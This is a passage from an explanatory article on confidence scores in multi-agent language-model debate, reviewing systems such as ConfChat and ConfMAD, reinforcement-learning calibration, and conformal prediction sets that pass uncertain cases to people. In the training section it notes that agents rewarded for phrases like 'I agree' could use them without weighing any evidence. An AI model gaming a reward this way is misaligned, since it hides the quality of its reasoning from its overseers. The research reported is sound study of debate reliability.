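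In the opening example, suppose B starts with a probability of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.70, and A starts with 0.20 and 0.30. The scores are 0.74 for B and 0.26 for A. After the peer says A, A rises to a probability of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.50, and B falls to 0.10 and 0.40. The new scores are 0.28 for B and 0.66 for A. Adding each answer's two scores gives 1.02 for B and 0.92 for A, so the model keeps B.

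ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points and kept accuracy fairly stable in later turns. It did better than a prompt warning the model about misleading users. But it gives the first answer the same influence whether the reply contains good evidence or none. None of the eight messages deliberately supplied the right answer, so the tests don't show how many corrections ConfChat would block. It is also slow because it computes five confidence scores for every token.

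### Debaters that see each other's scores

Models can also use each other's confidence scores. In ReConcile, an earlier system described in Lin and colleagues' survey, agents vote on the final answer, and each vote is weighted by the agent's recalibrated stated confidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) tested several versions of this idea in a system called ConfMAD.

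ConfMAD pairs GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Each model first answers alone and receives a score from 0 to 100, which is either its stated confidence or the likelihood of its answer. The models then take turns for two rounds, reading all earlier arguments, answers and scores before replying. They are prompted to pay special attention to the scores. If they still disagree at the end, the more confident model's answer is final.

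The next table shows accuracy averaged over both pairs and four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and exam questions. Calibrated scores use Platt scaling, described in the previous section.

| Scores that the debaters see | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Likelihood, uncalibrated | 74.4% |
| Likelihood, calibrated | 76.0% |
| Stated confidence, uncalibrated | 75.1% |
| Stated confidence, calibrated | 76.3% |

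Two thirds of the gain from stated confidence came without any calibration. A small part of the gain comes from how the system settles disagreements, since without scores the researchers chose between the two answers at random. For GPT-4o mini and Llama on MMLU, calibrated likelihood raised the system's accuracy by 5.0 points. The two models' own final answers improved by 4.2 points on average, which leaves about 0.9 points for the better tie-break.

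The scores became less informative during the debate. Lin and Hooi looked at MMLU questions on which GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed and one of them was right. Before the debate, the right model had the higher uncalibrated likelihood in 61% of these cases. After one round, that fell to 27%, so trusting the more confident model would usually have meant choosing the wrong answer. With calibration, the figure fell from 67% to 57%. The disagreements that remain after a round are probably harder, but the system still has to settle them. Lin and Hooi fitted the calibration only to answers the models gave before debating, which may explain why it wasn't more effective.

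Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found no such benefit when they ran ConfMAD on pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. ConfMAD scored within one point of ordinary debate on all five tasks. Both kinds of debate did worse than the best single model on four tasks: reading comprehension, hate speech and two sets of questions about a text's stance. Debate helped only on MMLU. Smaller models may not be able to use a peer's confidence score, which would fit their weak response to an adviser's stated accuracy.

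### Training agents to state and use confidence

Training might stop models from ignoring their peers' confidence scores or stating misleading ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In each debate, five copies of one model exchange reasoning, answers and confidence scores from 0 to 10.

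The first stage of training teaches the model to state calibrated confidence. Apart from scaling constants, the reward is:

reward = z × ln(w) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − w)

Here w is the stated confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model scores best on average by stating its true probability of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, it scores an average of −0.61 by stating 70% and −0.76 by stating 90%. The researchers had to use hard questions, because on easy ones the model was nearly always right with a confidence of 10 and had little to learn.

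After this stage, ECE on hard questions fell from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen. AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen. These figures were measured before the models learned to debate, so they don't show whether the confidence scores remain informative after an exchange.

In the second stage, the model reads its peers' answers and scores and revises its own answer. It is rewarded for being right and, to a lesser extent, for calibrated confidence. At first, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This encourages agents to mention their peers, but they could use such phrases without weighing any evidence.

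The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks. For the last two rows, the researchers also chose the five starting answers from ten samples to make them more varied.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Trained debate with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
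| Varied answers, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Trained debate with confidence beat a simple vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest estimate of what confidence itself contributes, because both include training and varied answers. They differ by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why confidence should help. If identical agents only count each other's answers, their average belief in the right answer doesn't change during a debate. For example, if 60% of the answers are right, counting them gives the right answer 60% of the support on average. If right answers come with a confidence of 8 and wrong ones with 6, weighting the answers by confidence raises this to 4.8/7.2, or 67%. But weighting helps only if right answers have higher confidence. In the ConfMAD disagreements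 where the wrong model usually had the higher likelihood, it would favour wrong answers.

A system can judge agents by their past accuracy instead of what they say about themselves. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent looks up similar past debates and checks how often a peer's position was right. It marks the peer's new answer as high-confidence only if that record is good enough. This requires a store of past debates with known answers, and a peer's record may be misleading on an unfamiliar kind of question.

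### Combining scores from before and after a debate

A debate produces several confidence scores, and the later ones often repeat the earlier ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence after debate correlated at 0.69 with their confidence before it, but only at 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. A system that treats every score as new evidence will therefore be overconfident.

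Elahi and colleagues propose a way to combine the scores from two agents that each answer once before debating and once afterwards. The system calibrates each model's scores, then keeps the later of its two answers only if the agent's confidence, measured in log-odds, has risen by more than a threshold learned from labelled examples. Otherwise it keeps the first answer.

The system then combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it chooses the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds. In both cases it multiplies the result by a discount w, because the agents have read each other's reasoning and copied votes add no evidence:

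combined log-odds = w × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) for agreement, or w × |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| for disagreement

Suppose the agents have 80% and 70% confidence. Without a discount, agreement gives 90% and disagreement gives 63%, as Bayes' rule does in the opening example. The median discount Elahi and colleagues fitted was 0.65, which lowers these figures to 81% and 59%. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of model pair and task. To measure how well confidence ranked the answers, they removed the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones. The median improvement over a debate held only when the agents disagreed was 2.4 points with likelihood and 2.2 with stated confidence. The discount reduced average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with likelihood and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It hardly affected the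 ranking, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive number preserves their order.

Accuracy changed less. Compared with the best single model, the method's average score on each task changed by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, while ordinary debate ranged from −8.2 to +4.4. The method's main benefit is therefore a more useful confidence score, without the large drops in accuracy that debate can cause.

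The rule for accepting a later answer works only if confidence rises more after good changes than after bad ones. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues collected, confidence rose more after a change in runs that ended with the right answer than in runs that ended with a wrong one. But with the six peers who gave no reasons, stated confidence fell by almost the same amount after good and bad changes, so the rule would have done little to separate them.

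### Prediction sets and wrong consensus

A system can list every answer it can't rule out, instead of giving one answer and a confidence score. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing this list, called a *prediction set*, so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called its *coverage*. The guarantee holds even if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method.

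Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers and records the probability the system gave to each right answer. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If it is 0.15, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The probability of the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. The 90% coverage is an average over all questions, so sets with only one answer may be right more or less often than that.

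*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages the three agents' probabilities. If only one answer remains in the set, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person. If the set is empty, the case gets a full review.

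The debates show why agreement alone isn't a safe reason to act. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions, and 23.9% of these disagreements ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. This rate was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. On other benchmarks, it was 35.1% for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and 28.9% for GPQA. Overall, 14.1% of MMLU-Pro debates ended in wrong consensus, including those where the agents agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

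With a 95% coverage target, the system had more than one answer left in 81.9% of the wrong-consensus cases, so it would have sent those cases to a person. It would also have sent 31.9% of the right-consensus cases. In total, it would have sent about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers, and roughly 70% of those 1,575 were right. Of the rest, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

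The combined figure hides large differences between subjects. In law, the system flagged 97.5% of cases where the consensus was wrong, but also 95.9% of cases where it was right, so it barely distinguished between them. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong cases. It did much better in physics, where it flagged 70.7% of wrong cases and 8.4% of right ones.

A simple rule, sending a question to a person whenever the highest average probability was below 95%, did nearly as well. It sent on 79.4% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer and 26.8% of the cases where they agreed on the right one. The conformal method also gives the person a list of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as only one answer remains.

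In a follow-up, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the system decide after each round of debate whether to act. The system finds past debates with a similar level of confidence, checks how often their answers were right, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It acts only if the result is above a threshold based on how many wrong actions the user will accept. On some benchmarks it acted on up to 84% of questions, and up to 96% of the answers it acted on were right.

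The margin makes the method very cautious. With the paper's settings, even if the 512 most similar debates had all ended with the right answer, the lower bound would be only 92%. The system therefore can't act unless the user allows up to about 13% of its actions to be wrong, although the actual rate was much lower. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how similar the past debates are, and the researchers can check those assumptions only partly.

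### Why the guarantee can fail after peers speak

A guarantee based on answers that models give alone can fail once they read other agents' answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* set the cut-off using answers that Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave alone, then measured coverage after the models read the answers of six invented peers.

| What the models read | Sets containing the right answer |
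|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% |
| Six peers with mixed answers | 94.2% |
| Six peers who were all right | 94.1% |
| Six peers who were all wrong | 73.9% |

Coverage fell because the peers changed the models' probabilities. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and a model working alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.55. After six peers choose a wrong answer, the right one might drop to 0.08 and the wrong one rise to 0.85. Only the wrong answer is then above the cut-off, so the set contains just that answer and the system looks certain. A common correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but it can't help here because the questions haven't changed.

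Setting a separate cut-off for each model didn't solve the problem either. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage was 90% for Gemma, 74% for Mistral, 72% for Llama, 61% for Qwen and only 63% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Confidence before the exchange didn't predict these differences. When alone, Gemma and the smaller Qwen gave right answers almost the same average probability, but the peers lowered it by 0.15 in Gemma and 0.75 in Qwen.

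This result is consistent with the coverage Wang and colleagues measured, which stayed between 93.0% and 97.6% for a 95% target. They set a new cut-off for each round using scores from real debates, so their calibration included the usual influence of the other agents. Their guarantee could fail if that influence changed, for example because a developer replaced one agent with a more persuasive model.

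In the experiment with invented peers, recalibrating on answers given after the peers spoke restored coverage to 90%. But the developer has to know in advance what kind of influence to include, and the answer sets become larger and therefore less useful. When the researchers averaged the four models' probabilities, recalibration increased the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.
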